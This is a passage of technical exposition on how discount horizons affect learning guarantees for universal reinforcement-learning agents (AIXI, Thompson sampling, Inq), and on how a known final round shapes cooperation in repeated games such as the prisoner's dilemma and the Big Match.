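Discounting alone doesn't guarantee learning. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent never tests lever B, so if B yields 1, the agent forgoes 0.4 at every step forever. With quadratic weights, the agent becomes more patient with age and tests B at step 25 or 26, which are equally good.

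Hutter proved a general result of this kind for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. In any countable class of these processes, the Bayesian agent's value converges to the best attainable value if the ratio $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ approaches 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit. The proof compares the agent with a policy that ignores all observations from before step $k$, acts at random for a while to estimate the environment's probabilities, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With $\gamma=0.95$, a random phase of 20 steps uses up 64% of the remaining discount weight at any age. With quadratic weights, it uses up 50% at age 20 and 1% at age 1,980.

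### Average and discounted value

Replacing a lifetime with a discount also changes the measure of success. Someone who cares about the long-run average may want to know whether the discounted value of the remaining future, as the agent ages, approaches the same number. We already know from Hutter's 2006 theorem that, for weights that never increase, the two limits are equal if both exist. Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$ (the remaining weight divided by the current weight) grows:

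- If $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$ grows at least in proportion to age, then the discounted value converges whenever the average does.
- If it grows at most in proportion to age, then the average converges whenever the discounted value does.

Quadratic and power weights meet both conditions, geometric weights only the second, and near-harmonic weights, $1/(k\ln^2 k)$, only the first.

With a short horizon, the value of a reward sequence can fail to converge to its long-run average. For example, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on have a long-run average of one half. Under geometric discounting, their normalized value alternates forever between $1/(1+\gamma)$ just before a 1 and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ just before a 0. These values are about 0.513 and 0.487 with $\gamma=0.95$, and two thirds and one third with $\gamma=0.5$.

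A long horizon can also make the discounted value converge when the average reward does not. Suppose the rewards come in runs of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The average has no limit, because it is one third after every run of 0s and close to two thirds after every run of 1s except the first. With near-harmonic weights, the effective horizon grows roughly as the square of the agent's age, so it covers more and more runs and the discounted value converges to one half. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows only as fast as the runs do, and the discounted value swings between one third and two thirds, as the average does.

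The proof for the first condition uses the fact that the average can converge only if runs of high or low reward become short compared with the agent's age. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, these runs also become short compared with the horizon, so the discounted value converges. The proof for the second condition swaps the roles of age and horizon. Neither condition can be weakened, because for any non-increasing weights that violate one of them, Hutter constructs rewards for which only one of the two limits exists.

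The theorem compares two measures of the same stream of rewards, so it doesn't imply that an agent maximizing discounted value also maximizes the average. In the take-or-invest example with $\gamma=0.4$, the agent takes one unit at every step, and both measures equal 1. If it had invested once, both would have risen to 2.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for an agent that has to learn its environment. Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the best attainable value in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the value of the agent's policy $\pi$. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

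$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the running average of this shortfall goes to zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty .$$

A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as the share of its time they take up tends to zero. Both definitions use the history that the agent's own actions have produced, so the comparison starts from whatever situation those actions have led to.

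### What deterministic agents cannot do

Lattimore and Hutter consider all deterministic environments that a program can compute. They prove that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal in this class if its discount weights are computable.

To follow the proof, suppose $\gamma=0.95$, playing "up" gives a reward of one half, and playing "down" gives none. An agent about to play down six times in a row has a value of at most 0.37, while always playing up has a value of 0.5. Therefore, after some step $T$, a strongly optimal agent never again plays down six times in a row.

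A second environment is identical until $T$. After $T$, the sixth down in a row pays 1, and so does every down from then on. The agent receives the same rewards as before and never discovers the difference. Its value stays at or below 0.5, although switching permanently to down would be worth $0.95^5\approx0.77$. The discount must be computable because it determines how long the run of downs must be in the second environment.

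Weak optimality allows the agent to keep exploring, but with quadratic weights the agent cannot meet even this standard. Suppose playing up gives a reward of 1/2 and playing down gives 1/4. Because the effective horizon equals the agent's age, a further reward can be worth finding even if the agent has to play down from step 1,000 to step 2,000 to unlock it. If the agent makes these long explorations infinitely often, its average value is at least 1/64 below the best possible each time it finishes one. If it eventually stops making them, the environment can be changed to include a reward that the agent will never find, and its value is then at least 1/8 below the best possible at every later step.

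Hutter recommended these weights in 2006. Lattimore later proved that a deterministic agent can be weakly optimal in this class only if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that a computable deterministic agent can't be weakly optimal under any discount. As in the proof that AIXI is uncomputable, an environment can run the agent's program and reward only the actions the agent doesn't take.

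### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it isn't, and that neither is any other Bayesian agent that considers all these environments.

His argument uses an environment in which one action gives a reward of one half and the other starts a stretch without reward, from which the agent cannot return for almost the whole effective horizon. Suppose AIXI explored this stretch infinitely often. Its actual value at the start of each exploration would approach zero. A Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own policy become accurate over time, so AIXI would also expect almost nothing at those moments. But it always gives the true environment at least some weight $w$, and in that environment it could get one half by not exploring. It can therefore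 always expect at least $w/2$, which contradicts its expecting almost nothing.

So AIXI stops exploring at some point. If the environment changes after that so that exploring leads to a permanent reward of 1, AIXI never finds out and gets one half less reward than it could at every step. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect, because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and further exploration isn't worthwhile.

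The environment in the proof has to calculate the length of the effective horizon, so the proof works only for computable discounts. It doesn't cover the weights $2^{-K(k)}$ that Hutter favoured in 2003, because no program can compute them. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal agents probably exist for some uncomputable discounts, but they expect these discounts to be pathological.

Orseau's result is compatible with Hutter's theorem for ergodic processes. Hutter's theorem assumes there is a sequence of policies that succeeds in every environment in the class, whatever has happened so far. Such a sequence exists for ergodic processes if the horizon grows, but not for all computable environments.

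### Exploring in bursts

With geometric discounting, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that works from a list of all computable deterministic environments:

1. It normally follows the optimal policy for the first environment on the list that fits its history.
2. At each step $k$, it has a probability of $1/k$ of starting a burst of about $\ln k$ random actions.

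On average, it explores on only about 100 of its first million steps, so exploration takes up a vanishing share of its time.

The true environment is on the list and always fits the history, so after finitely many changes the agent keeps one model forever. Suppose the optimal policy for this final model kept doing noticeably worse than the best policy. Infinitely many bursts would then start at steps where the two policies differ in value. With a geometric discount, such a difference must show up within some fixed number of steps, and the bursts eventually become longer than that. Each burst has the same positive chance of matching the best policy's actions for long enough to refute the model. With probability 1, some burst does refute it, which contradicts the agent keeping the model forever.

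The bursts have to grow because the agent doesn't know how many actions in a row it needs to try. Lattimore and Hutter expect the proof to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age. Lattimore later combined a Bayesian agent with bursts of exploration and proved that it is weakly optimal if its horizon grows steadily but more slowly than its age. This limit on the horizon's growth is the same as the one for deterministic agents.

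But learning can be extremely slow. Suppose that playing down ten times in a row unlocks a permanent reward, and that the agent has no reason to play down under its current model. By a rough calculation, it needs about $10^{26}$ steps to have an even chance of finding the reward. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour.

### Thompson sampling

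*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a different way of exploring, based on a 1933 method for problems like the two levers. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon covers all but a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining weight, and $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero over time.

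They prove that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that its expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment in the class. The class can be any countable set that contains the true environment, and its environments can involve chance.

Intuitively, the agent learns from most of its bad draws. If it draws an environment that is too optimistic, it gets lower rewards than it expected and lowers its belief in that environment. If it draws one that is too pessimistic, it may learn nothing. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent also keeps drawing environments whose optimal policies do well, and the higher rewards lower its belief in the pessimistic ones.

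This theorem requires only that the weights have a finite sum, so it also covers quadratic weights. This is possible because the expected shortfall can vanish even if long explorations never stop. For example, suppose that each time an agent with quadratic weights doubles in age, it independently chooses at random whether to explore until the next doubling, with probability $1/j$ of exploring at the $j$-th choice. The sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\ldots$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent explores infinitely often. But the probability that it is exploring at a given step approaches zero as it ages, so its expected shortfall vanishes. In a single life, the running average still dips again and again, so the agent isn't weakly optimal.

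Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal either. Suppose the agent has to take an exploratory action twice in a row to test for a hidden reward. After the first action, the best choice in the true environment may be to turn back, but the agent has committed itself to going on. In one such example with $\gamma=0.95$, the agent has to run the test infinitely often, and each time it falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.024.

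### A strongly optimal agent that randomizes

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) avoids this problem by letting the agent reconsider at every step. The agent, Inq, usually takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. It also considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, which are plans to learn as much as possible about the environment in $m$ steps. Its chance of taking the next step of an expedition is proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to $1/(m^2(m+1))$.

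At each step, Inq chooses to follow a ten-step expedition with probability at most 1 in 1,100, so it completes all ten steps with probability at most $4\times10^{-31}$. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent that always completed its long expeditions would drop sharply infinitely often.

Inq is provably strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has only a finite amount of information to gain, which means its chance of exploring goes to zero. But as long as an expedition remains informative, Inq has some chance of completing it, so expeditions of any fixed length eventually yield little new information. By then, Inq's predictions about every course of action of that length are accurate, and the action it judges best is close to the best one.

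This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent is strongly optimal, because that proof covers only deterministic agents. A deterministic agent that plays down six times in a row infinitely often has a low value at infinitely many fixed steps. An agent that randomizes can spread the loss over many steps.

For example, suppose an agent plays down with probability $t^{-1/6}$ at step $t$, independently each time. The chance of six downs in a row from step $t$ is roughly $1/t$, and these chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes such a run infinitely often and eventually unlocks the hidden reward. Its chance of playing down at any one step falls to 10% by step one million and 1% by step $10^{12}$, so until it finds the reward, its value approaches that of always playing up. The deterministic proof fails here because there is no step $T$ after which the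 agent stops making such runs.

Inq's guarantee requires a bounded horizon: for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there must be a fixed number of steps that, at any age of the agent, covers all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight. Geometric discounting meets this condition because its effective horizon is constant. If the horizon grew, Inq could learn to predict the next 100 steps, and later the next 1,000, yet still be wrong about later steps that carried significant weight at the time. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they leave the question open. The more recent universal agents in Meulemans and colleagues (2025) and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also use geometric discounting, so they don't test unbounded horizons.

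No program can run Inq in full, and Cohen and colleagues say that a simple change to Lattimore and Hutter's argument rules out every computable agent, randomized or not. They tested an approximation of Inq in simulated grids with one cell that pays out 75% of the time. The agents planned only six steps ahead. On a 10 by 10 grid, Inq did about as well as Thompson sampling and Lattimore's Bayesian agent with added exploration. On a 20 by 20 grid, it still matched the Bayesian agent and did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that Thompson sampling often drew an environment whose rewarding cell was more than six steps away, so it couldn't plan a path there and moved at random.

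The table compares the positive results.

| Agent | Guarantee | Environments | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent (Hutter) | strong | ergodic Markov decision processes | grows without limit |
| Bursts of random actions (Lattimore and Hutter) | weak | computable and deterministic | constant |
| Bayesian agent with added exploration (Lattimore) | weak | any countable class | grows more slowly than age |
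| Thompson sampling (Leike and colleagues) | in mean | any countable class | any, if the weights have a finite sum |
| Inq (Cohen and colleagues) | strong | all computable | bounded |

### Heaven, hell and regret

Asymptotic optimality does not limit how much reward the agent loses while it learns. A stricter measure is regret, the expected undiscounted reward that the agent gives up over its first $m$ steps compared with the best policy for those steps. If an agent learns well, its regret should grow more slowly than $m$, so that its average loss per step goes to zero.

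No agent can guarantee this in general environments. Suppose there are two possible environments. In one, the first action $\alpha$ leads to "hell", where every reward is 0 forever, and $\beta$ leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence. Whichever action it picks, its regret after $m$ steps is 0 in one environment and $m$ in the other. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is $m/2$ in both.

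Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. They compare two agents at step $t$, one that has acted optimally from the start and one that has followed the worst possible policy until then. An environment is recoverable if the difference between the expected values the two agents can still attain goes to zero as $t$ grows.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount. Suppose an agent can always undo its mistakes, but this takes ten steps without reward. With $\gamma=0.95$, those steps carry 40% of the remaining weight at every age, so the loss never shrinks. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows with age, and the steps carry 50% at age 10 but 1% at age 990, because the agent gives a larger share of the weight to the time after it has recovered.

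Leike and colleagues prove that in a recoverable environment, every agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than $m$, if the discount weights meet three conditions:

- **No weight is zero.** An agent with a fixed lifetime doesn't care what happens after its last step, so its regret can then grow at the maximum rate.
- **The weights never increase.** Otherwise the agent might make its costly mistakes at steps with low weights.
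- **The effective horizon grows more slowly than age.** If it grew in proportion to age, the agent could spend a constant share of its life exploring, again and again.

Geometric weights meet these conditions, but they make recoverability a very strong assumption, as the ten-step example shows. Quadratic weights make recovery easy but violate the third condition. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, whose effective horizon grows with the square root of age. With these weights, a ten-step recovery uses up about 5% of the remaining weight at age 10,000 and 0.5% at age one million. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean under any of these discounts, so it has low regret wherever the environment is recoverable and the three conditions hold. Inq's proof doesn't cover the square-root weights, because their horizon is unbounded.

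Conversely, low regret doesn't imply strong optimality. If an agent that discounts geometrically pulls a worthless lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and at every other step pulls one that gives a reward of 1, it makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps. But at each of those mistakes, however late, its value is at least $1-\gamma$ below the optimal value.

### Optimal after a disaster

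In the heaven-or-hell environment, an agent that lands in hell counts as asymptotically optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent "commits suicide" at the first step and receives a reward of 0 forever after, so it meets the strong standard despite being useless.

The standard can also force an agent into a disaster. Consider again the agent with $\gamma=0.95$ that gets one half for playing up and nothing for playing down. Suppose that six downs in a row unlock a permanent reward of 1 in environment A but lead to hell in environment B. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in A, in any of the senses above, must eventually make such a run with probability 1, since otherwise it would keep falling short of the optimal value by more than a quarter. A and B look identical until the agent makes the run. So if the class contains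 both environments, the agent also makes the run in B with probability 1, and from then on it gets nothing instead of one half per step.

Lattimore and Hutter think this seems to be an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps. Cohen and colleagues reply that we can still demand that an agent make the best of whatever situation it is in, even though we can't demand low regret in such environments.

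That reply is right about the heaven-or-hell choice, where every policy risks the same loss. It is less convincing for A and B, because an agent that always plays up is safe in both and gives up only the extra reward in A. Whether the run is worth the risk depends on how likely each environment is, but asymptotic optimality does not depend on those probabilities. AIXI accounts for them through its starting weights, so its refusal to keep exploring may be a sensible precaution in a world with traps. The objection is much weaker in a recoverable environment, where no mistake does lasting harm.

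## When several players know the final date

In a finite Markov decision process with a discount, the last step stops mattering once it is far enough away. But if the environment contains other agents who also plan ahead, a last round that everyone knows about can change what all of them do from the first round on, however distant it is.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

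Now suppose the same two players meet for 100 rounds and see each other's choices after each one. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 99, and since nothing they do there will affect round 100, they defect in round 99 as well. By backward induction, they defect in every round back to the first, and the same would be true if there were a million rounds. After 100 rounds, each player ends up with 100 units instead of 300.

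The conclusion holds for every Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (the game theorist's word for policies) in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose a player might still cooperate in some equilibrium, and consider the last round in which this can happen. After that round, both players defect and get 1 per round. If the player instead defected from that round on, they would gain at least one unit immediately and still get at least 1 in each later round, whatever the other player did. So the strategies weren't an equilibrium. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, an early version of a paper by the game theorist Abraham Neyman, notes that this also holds for correlated equilibria, in which the players can coordinate through outside signals.

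With no last round, the outcome can be very different. Let both players discount by $\gamma$ and threaten permanent retaliation: each cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, while one who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

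which means $\gamma\ge\frac12$. With $\gamma=0.9$, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. The threat is credible because defecting is the best response to a player who will always defect.

Always defecting is still an equilibrium of the infinite game, but so are many other patterns of play. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any possible average payoffs that give each player more than that player can secure alone (1 in this game). So an infinite horizon makes cooperation possible but doesn't predict it.

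Discounting doesn't remove the effect of a last round. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 rounds, the 2 extra units a player can gain by defecting in round 100 are worth about 0.00006 units at the start, but that is enough for the backward argument to work.

This is consistent with continuity at infinity, which ensures for a single agent that solutions for long lifetimes approach a solution of the infinite problem. The same happens here, since always defecting is an equilibrium of both the finite and infinite games. But a single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the solutions approach, whereas equilibria can differ in value. The equilibrium that the finite games lead to gives a payoff of 1 per round, and the infinite game has another that gives 3.

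### What the backward argument assumes

The argument for defecting in every round relies on three assumptions:

1. Both players know which round is the last, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge.
2. It is also common knowledge that both players are rational and care only about their own payoffs as given.
3. The one-round game has a single equilibrium, so there is only one way for the last round to go.

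Cooperation can return if any one of these fails, even slightly.

### A last round that is not common knowledge

The backward argument needs roughly one level of knowledge per round. In round 99, a player has to know that the other will defect in round 100. In round 98, a player has to know that the other knows this, and so on back to the start.

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge is enough for cooperation. His players always know the number of rounds $T$ to within a fixed number $K$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ they know $T$ exactly, and each knows that the other knows it, up to $\varepsilon T$ levels. With $T=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, they have a 99% chance of knowing the exact length, but their knowledge of what the other knows goes only ten levels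 deep, while the backward argument needs about a thousand levels.

Under these conditions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can approximate any outcome that is possible in the one-round game and gives each player at least what that player can secure alone. This holds for every one-round game, including the prisoner's dilemma.

In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) uses a more familiar kind of uncertainty. Two partners work on a joint project, and each knows when she will leave but not when the other will. The project ends when the first of them leaves. In each round, a partner can work, which lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, or shirk, which changes neither payoff. (Salmi's model allows any loss smaller than the other's gain.) The leaving dates are random, and each partner has the same chance $1-\delta$ of leaving after every round.

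Suppose Ann knows she will leave after round 50. She will shirk in round 50, but in round 49 she still wants Ben to work in the next round. Ben doesn't know when she will leave, so he will work in round 50 if she works in round 49 and he isn't about to leave himself. Working lowers her payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round with probability $\delta^2$, so she works if $\delta^2\ge\frac12$. With a 10% chance of leaving after each round, $\delta^2$ is 0.81, and the partners cooperate until one of them reaches their last round.

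The condition $\delta^2\ge\frac12$ would be the same if neither partner knew any dates and this were an ordinary game without a last round. If both dates were public, the partners would never cooperate. So knowing one's own deadline does no harm here, but shared knowledge of it destroys cooperation.

Salmi then lets the two dates coincide with probability $\alpha$. Simple retaliation fails in this example once $\alpha$ reaches one third, because Ann thinks it too likely that Ben is about to leave as well. But for almost every $\alpha$ below 1, she constructs another equilibrium in which the partners cooperate for a long time and start to randomize near their deadlines. As the chance of leaving in each round goes to zero, their average payoff approaches that of full cooperation. This holds even at $\alpha=0.999$, although there is no cooperation at $\alpha=1$.

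### A slight doubt about the other player

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) keep the last round common knowledge but change what one player, Column, believes about the other, Row. Column thinks there is a small probability $q$ that Row can only play tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Otherwise, Row is rational in the usual sense.

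If Row ever departs from tit for tat, Column learns that Row is rational. The backward argument then applies, and both defect until the end. A rational Row therefore has a reason to protect its reputation by playing tit for tat.

Column also has a reason to cooperate. Suppose there are $n$ rounds left and Column cooperated in the previous round. Column can keep cooperating until Row defects, and defect from then on. If Row plays tit for tat, this earns 2 more units per round than mutual defection, and if Row is rational, it loses at most 1 unit. The average gain is therefore at least $2qn-1$, or 19 units when $q=0.01$ and 1,000 rounds are left.

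By imitating tit for tat, Row gets nearly as much as Column does. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the proof shows that a rational Row imitates tit for tat with certainty as long as more than $6/q+2$ rounds remain, which is 602 rounds for $q=0.01$. During that time, Column learns nothing about which kind of player Row is.

Kreps and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper bound that depends on $q$ but not on the length of the game. If we exclude equilibria that are worse for the players than some other equilibrium, nobody defects while more than 603 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the players cooperate for at least the first 9,397. Kreps and colleagues note that such bounds are not tight. Even with $q=1$, the formula allows defection in the last nine rounds, although Column would then defect only in the last one.

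The doubt can be more indirect. Suppose Column knows that Row is rational, but Row isn't sure that Column knows this. Row then keeps up the imitation, hoping to deceive Column, and Column plays along because the pretence benefits both of them. The same reasoning applies to further levels of uncertainty, as long as Row's rationality never becomes common knowledge.

But not every small doubt helps players cooperate. A suspicion that Row always defects, for example, would do nothing. Kreps and colleagues also consider the suspicion that the other player might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. This helps only if both players have the suspicion, and even then mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

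### More than one way for the game to end

In the prisoner's dilemma, players cannot reward or punish each other in the last round, because both defect then whatever has happened before. They can if the one-round game has a second equilibrium. Suppose each player can also boycott the round, and that if either does, both get −2. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is a mutual boycott, since neither player can end it alone.

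In a two-round game, each player can plan to cooperate in round 1, then defect in round 2 if both cooperated and boycott round 2 otherwise. Cooperating in round 1 earns $3+1=4$ in total, and defecting earns $5-2=3$, so both cooperate in round 1. Over 100 rounds, the same threat sustains cooperation in the first 99, and each player gets an average of 2.98 per round. Both players benefit from having the option to boycott, even though using it would hurt them.

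Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for games of this kind. Under weak conditions, if the horizon is long enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can approximate any possible average payoffs that give each player at least what that player can secure alone. The main condition, as stated in their 1996 survey *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, is that each player gets different payoffs in at least two equilibria of the one-round game. The boycott game meets this condition, with payoffs of 1 and −2, but the ordinary dilemma doesn't.

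Benoît and Krishna also argue that game theorists have paid too much attention to whether the horizon is finite. They split any repeated game into a finite stretch and the "end-game" that follows, which may be finite or infinite. Cooperation and other outcomes are possible in the finite stretch if the end-game has several equilibria that differ enough to deter earlier deviations.

An infinite horizon isn't sufficient for cooperation if the chance of playing another round falls gradually from nearly 1 towards one half. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets $x=5$ while the other player gets −3. A player then gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator. Once the chance of continuing is close to one half, all future cooperation is worth only about 2, which is less than that gain, so from some round on nobody cooperates. The backward argument then starts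 from that round, and the players defect throughout even though the game has no last round.

If $x=4$, the gain from defecting is only 2. The chance of continuing stays slightly above one half, so future cooperation is worth slightly more than 2, and the threat of losing it deters defection in every round. The timing is identical in the two games, so the length of the horizon can't explain the difference.

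Players who settle for almost the best payoff can also cooperate to the end of an ordinary dilemma, as the economist Roy Radner showed in the 1980s. If both follow permanent retaliation for 100 rounds, the most either can gain by deviating is 2 units in the last round, or 0.02 per round on average. But a player who reconsiders in round 100 chooses between 3 and 5, and would have to accept an average loss of 2 rather than 0.02 to keep cooperating.

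### What people do

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a larger one of their own. In all six, participants played several matches, changing partners between matches. Each match was a complete repeated game of known length.

Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether people learn to defect. Selten and Stoecker found in 1986 that players began to defect earlier as they gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller found in 1993 that they began later. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round matches, first-round cooperation rose from 36% in the first match to 86% in the last, while tenth-round cooperation fell from 14% to 0%.

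In the new experiment, students at New York University played matches of four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 51 points, and mutual defection 39. In the "difficult" version, a lone defector got 87 and the other player got 5. In the "easy" version, these payoffs were 63 and 22. Each session had 20 or 30 matches, and each participant played only one version and one length.

Embrey and colleagues summarize each version by a single number. Imagine that a player considers only two strategies, permanent retaliation and always defecting, and thinks the partner will use one of them. The number is the probability of retaliation at which the player would be indifferent between the two. Rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. If $g$ is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, $\ell$ the loss from being the only cooperator, and $H$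 the number of rounds, the probability is

$$\frac{\ell}{(H-1)+\ell-g}.$$

A longer match lowers the minimum probability of facing a retaliating player at which cooperation is worthwhile, because there are more rounds to benefit from cooperation, while a retaliating player can be exploited only once. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ten rounds, this minimum is about 6%.

| Version | Rounds | Probability needed | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
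|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. The experiment tests this by comparing the difficult eight-round game with the easy four-round game. The eight-round game requires twice as many steps of backward reasoning, but the probability needed is the same in both. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them, so a longer horizon seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable.

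The experiment also explains the disagreement about experience. People gradually learned to use threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until some chosen round as long as the partner does, and then defects for the rest of the match. In the new experiment, the share of play consistent with such a strategy rose from 60% in the first match to 85% in the last. This reduced early defections from confusion or experimentation, so first-round cooperation could rise. But among pairs that did cooperate in the first round, the first defection came earlier with experience. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down became about one round earlier for every ten matches played.

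This is backward induction, but it happens very slowly. A player who expects the partner to defect from round 7 does best to defect from round 6, the partner can learn to expect that, and so on. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated many more matches. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after long experience, and some cooperation remained after 1,000 matches. In the other three versions, first-round cooperation fell below 10% fairly quickly.

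The results give some support to several of the explanations above. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* had tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. But in the simulations of Embrey and colleagues, removing the most cooperative participants sped up the collapse of cooperation only a little. Embrey and colleagues also estimate that many people in the easy eight-round game cooperated for longer than was optimal but lost very little by it, which fits Radner's idea of players who settle for almost the best payoff.

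### The horizon as players see it

If people cooperate in games with a known last round, one response is to model those games with an infinite horizon. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that a good model should describe a situation as the people in it perceive it. According to Benoît and Krishna, he held that players generally perceive repeated games as endless, even when the number of rounds is known and quite small. On this view, an infinite horizon would be the right model for a game of 20 rounds.

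Benoît and Krishna find it odd to suppose that otherwise rational players see 20 rounds as infinitely many. They also object that a model with no last round gives no reason to expect people to defect near the end, as they typically do.

The experiments support this objection. In the easy eight-round game, experienced players cooperated 88% of the time in the first round and 3% in the last, so they took the last round into account. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants in another experiment what they expected their partners to do. The participants were mostly accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a fixed length than in games that could always continue.

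This evidence is less damaging to Rubinstein's general principle than to its application to short games. The last round can have no effect on a player's thinking at the start of a game but determine it near the end. Neither a fixed horizon with full common knowledge nor an infinite horizon captures this change. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, try to represent such changes of perspective mathematically. They attribute the paradox to the standard number system, which they consider a poor model of how people perceive infinity, and replace it with an alternative set theory in which a long history can look different from different points of view.

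### The Big Match

In the prisoner's dilemma, the horizon matters because the players could gain by cooperating. It can also matter in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss and they have no reason to cooperate. The value of such a game is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, which is also the most the second player has to concede.

The best-known example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. In each round, player 2 secretly writes down 0 or 1 and player 1 guesses the number. Player 1 gets 1 unit for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Play continues after a guess of 0, but after a guess of 1, that round's payoff repeats in every remaining round. Player 1 therefore wants to guess 1 in a round when player 2 has written 1.

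Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of one half by tossing a coin in every round. Player 1 can guarantee that average in a game of any fixed length by guessing 1 with probability $1/(n+1)$ when $n$ rounds are left. To check this, suppose that $n-1$ rounds are worth a total of $(n-1)/2$, and let $p$ be the probability of guessing 1.

- If player 2 writes 1, player 1 expects $pn+(1-p)\frac{n-1}2$.
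- If player 2 writes 0, player 1 expects $(1-p)\left(1+\frac{n-1}2\right)=(1-p)\frac{n+1}2$.

The two amounts are equal when $pn=1-p$, which gives $p=1/(n+1)$. Both are then $n/2$, or one half per round.

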